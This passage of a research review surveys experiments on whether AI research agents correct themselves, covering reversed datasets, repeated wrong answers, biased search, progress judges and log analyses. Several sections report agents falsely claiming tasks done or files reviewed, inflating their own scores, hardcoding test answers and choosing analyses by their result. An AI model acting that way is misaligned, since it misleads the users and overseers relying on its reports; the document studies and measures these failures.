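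When the relevant data were withdrawn, the agents came closer to pure elaboration. The median run took 49 seconds instead of 30, and the extra analysis mostly confirmed that the gene or group of cells was missing. The agents said that the question couldn't be answered from the data in only 35% of these runs, and in 84% of those they still gave the official answer. The answer format was partly responsible because it had no option for "don't know". When Zhang and Li added one, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs on withdrawn data and never on intact data.

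The ranking of the agents is less certain than the overall pattern. Haiku, the least accurate model with intact data, followed reversals most often, but 18 questions are too few to show that more knowledgeable models follow them less. Resampling the questions gives a 95% interval of 39% to 80% for Opus and 52% to 91% for Haiku. Haiku also leads in evidence-grounded accuracy partly because it changed its answer after withdrawal without explaining why. Under a stricter version of this measure that requires an explicit statement, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

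### Hiding the gene names

An agent might keep the old answer because it relies on its prior knowledge instead of the file, or because it analyses the file badly. To distinguish these causes, Zhang and Li took ten questions that name genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the question and the data. The numbers stayed the same, so the analysis was no easier.

| Claude agents, ten questions | Gene names shown | Gene names hidden |
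|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

With the names hidden, the agents followed the reversed data nearly every time. The GPT models also improved, Sol from 53% to 93% and Terra from 53% to 87%. So the agents could read the reversed evidence all along, but what they knew about the genes kept them from acting on it. That may not be the whole explanation, because hiding the names also removes other cues, such as a reason to suspect that something is wrong with the file. Ten questions is a small sample, but a 35-point jump is large enough to remain when the questions are resampled.

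Evidence-grounded accuracy stopped at 69% because agents could still answer by elimination when a gene was missing. They checked the three coded genes that remained, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one.

Zhang and Li also used four synthetic genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, where the agents had little to remember because a program had generated the data. The answers are quantities, and the edits change the true values in a known way. In one problem, swapping the patient and control samples should reverse the sign of the estimated difference. Opus estimated 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 on the swapped data. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so the official grader marked both answers wrong, although the sign of the estimate reversed as it should have.

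Across all four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed as they should 53% of the time, and two runs on identical data agreed 47% of the time. The agents in this experiment seem to be limited by imprecise analysis, not loyalty to an earlier answer. When Zhang and Li scrambled the genetic data in two of the problems, the agents never reported that the signal was gone. They fitted a model and gave an estimate near zero. That estimate follows the data, but a reader would also want to know that the signal was gone.

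A discovery system can also use a statistical test to decide which hypotheses to keep. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them on data it has held back. The paper reports that on a dataset altered to contradict common knowledge, the model kept proposing hypotheses from memory, round after round. The test rejected most of the proposals, and those that survived followed the altered data. Asking the model to reflect on past hypotheses and their test results raised the share of proposals that came from the data.

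### Replaying a model's own wrong answer

In the single-cell questions, the model's prior answer was correct, and the experimenters made the data contradict it. The opposite case, in which the model starts out wrong and then receives good evidence, matters more for self-correction. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested this case with BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents.

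The experimenters first asked each of four open models every question without any documents. When a model answered wrongly, they added that answer to the conversation as an earlier assistant reply, either hedged ("My best guess is...") or stated as fact. In a third version, a user insisted on the answer and asked for confirmation. The model then received one of four kinds of evidence and answered again. It had no search tool, so it always saw the evidence the experimenters chose. The full experiment covered 709 questions and over 26,000 responses.

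The next table gives the share of responses that repeated the wrong answer after the confident version.

| Evidence supplied | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron | Gemma | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 71.6% |
| Related text without the answer | 37.9% | 88.9% | 50.0% | 63.0% |
| Relevant sources without the answer | 26.2% | 75.3% | 29.3% | 35.9% |
| Sources that contain the answer | 2.1% | 27.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

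In the top row, the models had nothing new to read and nearly always repeated their earlier answers, as the sceptic would predict. In the bottom row, three of the four almost never did, and they correctly answered between 93% and 95% of the questions, all of which they had previously got wrong. A model usually drops its earlier mistake when it has a passage that contains the answer.

Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model, was the exception. It was right 73.2% of the time when given the same passages with no earlier answer in the conversation, but 57.2% of the time when its own wrong answer, stated confidently, came first. That is a loss of 16.1 points, calculated before rounding. Over 523 questions, it lost 102 correct answers and gained 18. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, the loss was 32.9 points. gpt-oss lost 12.6 points under the same pressure, but more often by declining to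 answer than by agreeing with the user.

The two middle rows probably resemble real research most closely, since agents spend much of their time reading documents that are relevant but don't settle the question. In these conditions, the earlier answer strongly influenced Gemma's response. Given related text without the answer, and no earlier answer in the conversation, Gemma declined to answer 383 questions. When the conversation also included a confident wrong answer that Gemma itself had produced, it declined 190 of those questions and adopted the wrong answer on 160, even though the documents were the same.

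Despite their apparent conflict, these results and Zhang and Li's both suggest that an agent's chance of leaving its first answer depends on how confident the model is in that answer and how plainly the evidence contradicts it. A model presumably has little confidence in a wrong guess at an obscure question, and a passage that states the answer is easy to use. The marker genes, by contrast, are textbook knowledge, and the evidence against them is a column of numbers that might be mislabelled.

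### Failing to find, open, accept or report

In these experiments, the model received the evidence directly. An agent that searches for itself can fail in more ways. It may never find the contrary document, see it in the search results but not open it, read it but keep its original answer, or accept the correction but fail to deliver a usable answer. All four failures look the same in a final score, but they need different fixes.

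In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tracked whether agents found evidence against a wrong hypothesis that the user gave them before the search. The agents searched small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, invented so that no model could already know the answers. The hypothesis reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol by 43.5 and 42.0 points, and documents that contradicted it appeared in their search results 55.5 and 41.0 points less often. These two agents seem to have searched for what the user had told them. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost between 15 and 22 points, but the contrary documents appeared in their results about as often as before, so their errors arose after the search. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no more than 2 points or gained slightly.

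Pagadala and colleagues placed a page with the answer at the top of an agent's first search results, but the agent still had to open it. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Better search doesn't help much if agents don't read the results. In a separate test, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer pages found by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5 points.

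Opening the correct document does not guarantee a correct answer either. Xiao and Yu listed a misleading document first and the correct one after it. Opus 5 never gave the misleading answer in the 58 runs where it opened the correct document, but gave it in 43% of the runs where it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 gave the misleading answer in 66% of the 181 runs where it opened the correct document. Recorded logs also show that scientific agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of annotated tasks, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*.

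Pagadala and colleagues put the decisive passage in the agent's context, so it didn't have to find or open it, and then let the agent search freely. This raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with supplying an irrelevant passage. With the decisive passage, Qwen3.5 got 44 of 50 runs right. Nemotron got only 21 of 52 right, although it had scored 89% with the same passages when it couldn't search.

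Most of Nemotron's shortfall came from not reporting an answer. In 19 of 51 completed runs, it had the answer in its context from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds, then returned nothing, even when asked for a final answer. In those runs it failed to correct the user's error, but it didn't return to the first answer. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it gave a readable answer.

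These runs involved only 25 or 26 questions per model, with the models' thinking mode switched off. The scorer also rejected answers in bold type, and accepting them would have added four correct runs for Nemotron. In another test, a small model's answers were all correct, but the scorer rejected the ones that ended with a source marker. This made the model appear to lose 38.5 points of accuracy when it saw a wrong hint.

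### Leads that failed and evidence that isn't there

An agent's history can also make it less likely to change direction. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten steps along a dead end and compared it with an equally long record of neutral work. The dead-end record reduced switching to the productive line of search by 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and by 3.6 to 17.4 points for seven other models, but did not reduce it for MiniMax M2.5. The record's length alone affected only Qwen3-Next. Describing the work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference, so the effect looks more like self-conditioning than attachment to past work.

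Agents can also abandon a first answer when they shouldn't. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test in which the search tool worked normally but every document that supported the right answer was missing. With no tools, six models had answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With the search tool, the average fell to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

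If agents simply kept the answer they remembered, fruitless searches would have lowered their accuracy only slightly. The paper's interpretation is that agents use search to confirm their guesses and lose direction when they can't. Its logs support the first part. More than half of the search queries came from ideas that first appeared in the model's reasoning, and in ordinary searches the agents used the supporting evidence they retrieved less than a third of the time. The accuracy figures don't separate runs that switched to a wrong answer from runs that gave no answer, and Nemotron's record suggests that runs with no answer could be common.

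In Zhang and Li's withdrawal test, by contrast, agents kept the right answer almost regardless of what evidence was withdrawn. They had to choose one of four options. A remembered answer is much easier to lose when the question is open and there are thousands of distracting documents.

### When keeping the old answer is reasonable

A biologist who opened a file in which PAX7 marked blood-vessel cells would suspect an error in the file. This is reasonable under Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose an agent gives odds of 99 to 1 that PECAM1 is the right marker, and the swapped data favour PAX7 by 20 to 1. The odds are still about 5 to 1 for PECAM1, a probability of 83%, so the agent is right to keep its answer about human biology.

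The wording of the question strengthens this objection. The question is which marker "was used" in a study, and editing a copy of the data doesn't change what the researchers did. If the question is read literally, PECAM1 is the correct answer in all three versions.

When the data conflict with what an agent already knows, the agent should flag the conflict. People hand over a dataset to learn what it shows, and an answer from memory that looks like a result of the analysis misleads them even when it is true. Claude Sonnet 5 came close to the ideal on a question about RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, whose activity Zhang and Li had moved to the cone cells in the dataset. Sonnet found the discrepancy, wrote that the RHO column looked "mis-annotated", and explained that it had chosen rods from known biology and not from the data. The formula for evidence-grounded accuracy seems too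 strict to me here. It counts Sonnet's answer as a failure because it accepts a flag only when evidence is missing, not when it is reversed.

Allowing for such cases still wouldn't justify most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal, because those runs never mentioned a conflict. Agents also had to rate how well the data supported their answer, and they claimed full support in only 13% of these runs, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal. So the agents often noticed a problem and reflected it in the rating, but didn't tell the reader what it was. Agents followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, 67% of the time, compared with 61% overall. An agent that was only guarding against corrupt files should have followed these ordinary-looking reversals much more readily, which counts against a purely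 rational explanation.

Models can also give new data too much weight. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared models' changing beliefs with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner and found that the models updated more on each new result than it justified.

Watching which analyses an agent accepts is a sharper way to tell reasonable caution from bias. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were the same whether the exposure was labelled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". In one set of records the exposure was harmful, and a standard analysis showed it. Mistakenly adjusting for doctor's visits and medication that came after the exposure made the estimated harm shrink or vanish.

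GLM-5.2 found harm in every alcohol run and in 12% of the vaccine runs. Bayesian reasoning from a sensible prior could explain that difference by itself, but the agents also worked differently depending on the label. After running the correct analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of about one more command when the label was alcohol and about 4.5 more when it was vaccination. It ended up reporting the mistaken analysis in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccine runs.

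Yang used a second set of records to test whether the agent believed that vaccines and alcohol call for different adjustments. In these records the exposure was harmless, and the same mistake made it look harmful. If that belief explained the first result, the agent should have reported the mistaken analysis more often for vaccination in both sets. GLM-5.2 reported it more often for vaccination in the first set (72% against 40% for alcohol) but more often for alcohol in the second (20% against none for vaccination). Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same reversal at lower rates. These agents chose the method partly by its result, which no prior can justify. Yang calls the evidence for such motivated reasoning suggestive, because it is clearest in the medical task and weaker in the tasks on election fraud and military forecasts.

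Either case is a problem for the user, because neither the task nor the report states the agent's prior beliefs. The user might not expect the agent to have a view, or might expect a different one. Clearer instructions helped somewhat. When Yang specified the effect to estimate and pointed out which measurements came after the exposure, GLM-5.2 found harm in 46% of vaccine runs, still well below the 100% for alcohol. Even without this help, GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same yes-or-no conclusions in the medical task under every label, and its logs often showed it applying one fixed rule for choosing the analysis, regardless of the result.

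## Experiments that change who judges the agent's progress

An agent that works for hours must repeatedly decide whether its latest change was an improvement. If it decides wrongly, it builds on a mistake or discards a good idea, even if its evidence was sound. Researchers can study this decision separately by keeping the agent and the task the same and changing only who approves the work.

### An agent that edits a sign-up page

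Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent a website's sign-up pages and asked it to get as many sign-ups as possible. The agent could edit the landing page, the steps a visitor goes through and the marketing text. In each cycle it proposed a change, which an evaluator accepted or rejected. Accepted changes went live, and the software reverted rejected ones. The agent read the evaluator's feedback before proposing its next change. Each run lasted six cycles.

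A program simulated the visitors and calculated their chance of signing up from four properties of the site: whether the page clearly invited them to sign up, how large the page was, how many steps the sign-up process had and how long the text was. It reused the same visitors in every cycle, so random variation couldn't affect the comparison. The agent had no access to the simulation, so it learned the number of sign-ups only if the evaluator's feedback included it.

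Park and Choi compared three evaluators. The first accepted any change that the agent had actually made and given a reason for. The second was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact edits and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and watch for decorative additions that make a page heavier. The third accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose, and it gave the agent the new count and the amount by which it had changed.

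Three runs per evaluator gave 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but 56% of its changes left sign-ups unchanged or reduced them. The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| | Agent's own word | Stronger model | Sign-up count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that brought no gain | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Real improvements rejected | 0% | 38% | 0% |
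| Average sign-ups at the best point | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Average sign-ups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The zeros in the last column follow from the acceptance rule and aren't findings. In the other two columns, every accepted change that brought no gain reduced sign-ups.

In one run where the agent approved its own work, the site began with 33 sign-ups. The agent removed two unnecessary steps, which raised the count to 47, and rewrote the landing page around a clear invitation, which raised it to 95. It then removed a verification step, which raised the count to 104. After the agent added an email field, a customer testimonial and text about the product's popularity, the count fell to 91.

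This run doesn't fit the strong form of the sceptic's claim well. The agent got no signal from visitors, yet it moved far beyond its first change and roughly tripled the sign-ups. But it couldn't tell when its changes had started to cause harm. The experiment also has no single-prompt baseline, so it can't show how much of the gain one long reply would have achieved.

The stronger model was more selective but not clearly better at telling good changes from bad. Its percentages correspond to accepting 9 of the 18 changes, 4 of which were regressions, and rejecting 3 of the 8 real improvements. Accepting 9 of the 18 at random would do at least as well about a third of the time.

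The model's reasons were still sensible. It approved a styled banner with a list of benefits because the change looked clean, but the heavier page lost 23 sign-ups. It rejected two rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16 sign-ups because it suspected broken links. It also rejected removing a verification step, which would have gained 7 sign-ups in the simulation, because that would only bring in unverified users, and many site owners would agree.

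### Where the correction came from

The third evaluator both blocked harmful changes and gave the agent numbers to learn from. To separate these effects, Park and Choi ran it three more times, telling the agent only whether the evaluator had accepted the change. The final count averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers, and the individual runs overlapped widely. One bit of outside information per cycle was therefore nearly as useful as the full numbers.

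The agent's proposals didn't get noticeably better either. The share that failed to raise sign-ups was 56% under each of the three original evaluators and 50% with accept-or-reject feedback. The advantage of the sign-up count therefore seems to come mostly from the evaluator keeping only the good proposals. In the transition model, this is like setting k, the chance that a right answer survives a round of revision, to 1.

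Equal failure rates could hide some learning, because an agent working on a better page has fewer easy improvements left. The draft is also inconsistent, because its results give equal rates but its discussion of limits says that the agent proposed fewer harmful changes when the count was the judge.

Selection of this kind shows that an agent can produce better work but fail to recognise that it is better. It isn't self-correction in the strict sense, because something outside the agent identified the error.

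### A task the judge could check

Park and Choi then gave the same agent and evaluators a task where anyone could check success from the files. The site had to contain a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The evaluators all had this list.

The stronger model now accepted every change that met another requirement and rejected the rest. When the agent approved its own changes, half of those it accepted achieved nothing. After meeting all five requirements, the agent went on to elaborate by polishing the wording and adding placeholder text.

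Park and Choi conclude that the judge failed on the first task because it lacked information, not ability. It could work out a page's size and text length from the files, but not how much either would affect visitors. The comparison supports this, but the second task was also much easier, because counting five features takes less skill than predicting how people behave, even for a judge with all the relevant facts.

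### How much weight the experiment can bear

The paper is a preliminary draft by two independent researchers. It tests one agent model and one stronger judge, with three short runs per condition. Park and Choi changed their main measure after registering it in advance. The registered version counted only accepted changes that left sign-ups exactly the same, so all three evaluators would score zero on the first task, where the bad changes they accepted lowered sign-ups. The new definition is more sensible, and the paper discloses the change and reports both results.

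The simulated public is a bigger limitation. The researchers chose how much each property of the site mattered, and the judge had no way to learn those weights. If they had given customer testimonials a positive effect, the agent and the judge would both have looked wiser. Park and Choi claim only that a gap exists, not that it would be the same size elsewhere. They point out that most ideas experts find plausible fail to help in real online experiments.

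Some direct evidence suggests that real visitors are also hard to predict. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested whether a model could look at screenshots of two web pages and predict which one won a real A/B test, in which different visitors see different versions. Mostly it couldn't, except when its predictions were confident. Judges with different models or prompts agreed closely with each other but only weakly with the test results, so a panel of 16 votes was worth about two independent ones. Fifteen human experts did no better than chance. The report comes from a company, Squoosh, so independent replication would be useful. If the result holds up, adding more judges that make the same mistakes won't do much to replace a test on real visitors.

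A real measurement would also be less reliable than the simulated one, which was immediate and free of noise. Suppose a change raises the true sign-up rate from 10% to 11%, and 1,000 different visitors see each version. The expected gain is 10 sign-ups, but about a quarter of the time, the new version would get no more sign-ups than the old one by chance. An evaluator that accepts any increase would also accept nearly half of the changes that have no effect. Real tests therefore need more visitors or a stricter rule for accepting changes, and an agent may have to wait days for each result.

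### The field record behind the experiment

Park and Choi got the idea from a consumer web service where an autonomous loop ran 61 cycles over about six weeks. The loop judged each cycle by whether it had produced a new way of analysing the situation, and accepted all 57 it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, sign-ups, payments and search indexing were flat or at zero.

The loop detected the stagnation but continued, because a new analysis of the stagnation also counted as progress. When the operators changed the criterion for progress to real outcomes and had a separate program enforce it, the loop switched from writing analyses to releasing changes in the next cycles.

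This closely resembles the endless elaboration that the sceptic describes, but it is one anonymous case with no comparison group. The operators also changed the goal and the judge together. An agent rewarded for analysis may produce analysis simply because its operators asked for it. Park and Choi present the record as motivation and make no causal claim from it.

### Essays that score themselves

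Two years earlier, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had found a similar gap between self-assigned scores and quality in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays written by people and used one model as both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the model scored an essay against a rubric, suggested improvements, and then rewrote the essay. Human annotators with a background in the humanities scored the same essays without seeing the earlier versions.

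GPT-3.5's scores for its own work rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving by both measures. GPT-4 also inflated its own scores, but the effect was weaker because the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models.

Pan and colleagues compared two judges built from the same model. One took part in the dialogue with the author, and the other saw each essay on its own. The second judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also shrank, and was no longer statistically significant, when author and judge saw different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way.

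A fresh reader can therefore help when the text contains everything needed to judge it, as an essay does. Park and Choi's judge lacked facts that were not in the files, so no other reader of those files could have found them either. Research agents that review their own papers can face both problems at once, since a paper may be badly argued and also rest on an experiment that went wrong.

### False declarations of success

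Misjudging progress does the most damage when an agent wrongly decides that it has finished. In many loops a final message ends the run, so the agent can't correct the mistake later.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents falsely claim success in tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it has processed a refund when the database contains none. Among 1,730 failed runs by eight families of models, false claims made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was solved. This check may have discouraged false claims or exposed them early. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only the telecom tasks had such a check and they produced just 15 false successes.

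In a second benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents judged whether they had succeeded at their own tasks, and they marked 75.8% of the failed tasks as successes. That figure isn't a general error rate, because it comes from older models such as GPT-4o and leaves out agents that gave no verdict or always reported success.

Advani also asked five models to spot the false successes in tau2-bench. He scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64, and giving judges the full task specification didn't raise the best score. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages. A simple classifier trained on the wording of labelled examples scored 0.83 on new tasks. If people could review only a tenth of the runs, they would find 72% of the false successes by using the classifier to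 choose which runs to review, compared with 13% by using the best judge.

This complicates Park and Choi's explanation. The judges in Advani's test could read the tool calls and their results, so with the specification they had most of what they needed to tell whether the task was done. A judge needs access to the facts but also has to use them. The classifier recognises typical wording and doesn't verify anything either. Its score fell to about 0.7 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks without retraining.

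Newer agents make false claims even about their own actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files that fitted within each model's context. A file counted as covered if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

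The agent's own transcript showed which files it had opened, so it needed no outside information to report this correctly. The false claims also hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the five scenarios to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the rates don't apply to agent work in general. An ordinary program can catch this kind of error by comparing the list of files with the log.

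### When reading the record is enough

Model judges can do well when a fault is plainly visible. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems and an easy way to cheat, such as writing the expected test answers directly into the program. Most of the model judges that read the finished code made few or no errors on problems with a clear specification, and hidden tests added little. The judges did less well on ambiguous problems, where people could also disagree about what counted as cheating. The dataset contained only 12 confirmed cases of cheating.

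Park and Choi see this as support for their boundary, and it does fit. If a program looks up its answers in the test file, the evidence of cheating is in a few readable lines. It is harder to tell whether an honest program is correct, because that depends on what happens when it runs.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this harder judgment on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote each repair, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it worked. The second agent could explore the code but couldn't run it.

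| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced this overconfidence by up to 15 points. The GPT model lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad repairs, but the difference could be due to chance.

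In one case, a repair added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the code further, found that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The repair failed. A reader had to follow the code through several steps to find the fault, but running the program would have exposed it directly. Agents have some of their clearest successes on tasks where an automatic check exposes faults this way after every attempt.

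## Analyses of reasoning steps in scientific agents' logs

An agent's log contains every action it took and every result it received, usually with written reasoning in between. Researchers can't prove from a log that the agent relied on its evidence, for the reason Zhang and Li gave, but they can find the step where it disregarded a contrary result. If they label the steps in many logs, they can also count how often this happens.

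The main study of this kind is the source of the Science News report on agents that ignore evidence. Kevin Jablonka of Friedrich Schiller University Jena, N. M. Anoop Krishnan of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and their colleagues released it in April 2026. They built a test framework called Corral, in which agents completed more than 25,000 runs across eight domains. Some tasks follow a known workflow, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution or the structure of a molecule.

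The Corral team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in two simple scaffolds. One, ReAct, prompts the model to write out its reasoning around each tool call. The other only passes tool calls and results back and forth.

### From log to graph

The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label about 620 ReAct logs, choosing that scaffold because its logs contain written reasoning. The model made two passes, marking individual steps in the first.

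| Label | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | a claim about the answer that the agent could still revise |
| Test | an action that seeks new information |
| Evidence | whatever a tool returned |
| Judgement | an interpretation that goes beyond repeating a result |
| Commitment | settling on an answer that the evidence doesn't yet fully support |

In the second pass, Claude linked the steps with arrows. An arrow can connect a hypothesis to the test that addresses it, a test to its result, or a result to a hypothesis that it informs or contradicts. An update is an arrow from one hypothesis to a later one that revises it. Claude was told to support every label and arrow with a quote from the log. The team then searched the graphs for predefined patterns. For example, a piece of evidence counts as not taken up if no arrow leads from it to a later step.

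In one log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, in which the size of each signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it. It suspected a particular isopropyl ester and simulated that compound's spectrum. The relevant part of the graph looks like this:

```
Test         simulate the spectrum of the isopropyl ester
   | observes
   v
Evidence     simulated signal: 6 hydrogens; measured: 3
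   | informs
   v
Judgement    the compound isn't the isopropyl ester
   | contradicts
   v
Hypothesis   the compound is the isopropyl ester
   X  no update to a new hypothesis

Commitment   submit the isopropyl ester
```

The agent noted the contradiction but attributed it to errors in the simulation and submitted the same compound. This was a poor explanation, because the number of hydrogen atoms follows from the structure, and a rough simulation wouldn't double it.

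### What the graphs contained

The table gives the share of logs that contained each pattern, first overall and then by model.

| Pattern | All logs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence not taken up | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No belief update | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

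Most logs contain no revised hypothesis, which fits the sceptic's weaker claim that agents usually keep their first answer. But agents did revise after contrary evidence in about a quarter of logs, which counts against the stronger claim that they never correct themselves.

However, these figures are shares of logs, so a log counts toward the 68% even if the agent left only one result unused. If an agent receives 20 results per log and has a 5% chance of leaving each one unused, 64% of its logs will contain at least one unused result. The coding rules also treat every tool output as evidence, even a list of files, so some of what the agents ignored was probably unimportant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of unused evidence, but it was also generally the most accurate of the three models and tended to make the most tool calls.

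A log without an update doesn't necessarily show a failure. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, and an agent following a workflow may never need a hypothesis. In 51% to 78% of logs, depending on the model, the agent formed at least one hypothesis after seeing evidence. Keeping such a hypothesis is different from returning to the answer the model would have given in a single turn, before seeing any results.

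### How reliable the labels are

Three experts checked Claude's labels and arrows on a sample of 25 logs. They agreed with Claude on 95.7% of them, and with each other on 92.6%. Reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree by default, so these figures are limited evidence that the labels and arrows are accurate. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.067, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is often misleadingly low when nearly all items fall into one category, and a version that corrects for this was 0.853. But the reviewers differed in strictness, with one rejecting about 13% of the arrows and another 0.2%.

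Missing arrows are a bigger concern because the rates for unused evidence and absent updates depend on them. The team had told Claude to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and the experts seem to have judged only the arrows it drew, which wouldn't reveal the ones it missed. Claude also read each log in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily overlook a result that the agent used 30 messages later. Missing arrows would make the agents look worse than they were.

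The study's figures for individual models aren't consistent either. In the appendix table, Claude revises after refutation in 41% of logs and GPT-4o in 21%, but the accompanying text gives 4% and 1%. The table fits the overall rate of 26% much better, so the text may describe an earlier version of the analysis.

A separate exercise that didn't use a model for labelling gives the general pattern better support. Experts read 773 logs from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering both scaffolds, and marked notable steps by hand. These agents often checked their work but seldom changed direction. The experts found 1,433 attempts to validate a result, 1,465 cases of repeated tool calls that made no use of new information, and only 176 cases where the agent recognised a dead end and switched to another approach. Only one expert read each log, so there is no measure of how far a second reader would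 have agreed.

Neither analysis could detect a revision that the agent never wrote down. If an agent considers two hypotheses and drops one before mentioning it, the log will contain only the other.

### Model and scaffold

The Corral team also asked whether success depended more on the model or on the scaffold. They gave each model quiz questions about the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires, and estimated its ability from the answers with a standard model from educational testing:

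P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The team then used these abilities, along with the scaffold and the task, to predict which runs would succeed. Differences in the models' knowledge and reasoning ability together accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%. The team concludes that better scaffolds alone can't fix the reasoning they observed.

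That conclusion is stronger than the data support. A factor's share of variance depends on how much it varies in the experiment, and this experiment compared three very different models in two similar scaffolds. The team deliberately left out more elaborate scaffolds, such as those with separate planners or several agents.

Even these two scaffolds sometimes made a large difference. On one task, building a model of a molecule on a catalyst's surface, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.00 with plain tool calling and 0.00 with ReAct. Formatting errors probably caused the gap, since 41% of this model's logs contained malformed output. On the harder tasks of identifying ions, Claude did at least as well with ReAct as with plain tool calling, and sometimes clearly better. At the middle level of difficulty, it scored 0.46 with ReAct and 0.22 with plain tool calling. The statistical model assumes that a scaffold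 has the same effect on every language model, so opposite effects like these partly cancel out.

### Continuing an earlier run

In another experiment, the team replayed part of a recorded run, either its first one or two steps or all but its last one or two, and let a new agent continue from there. The software repeated the original tool calls, so the new agent faced the same situation as the earlier one and had no sign that another run had produced its history. The team used tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time and ran 15 trials per condition.

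On workflow tasks, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise the success rate. On tasks that required hypotheses, early steps from a successful run hardly helped and sometimes hurt. The success rate on these tasks rose sharply only when the agent was given nearly the whole run, when little reasoning was left.

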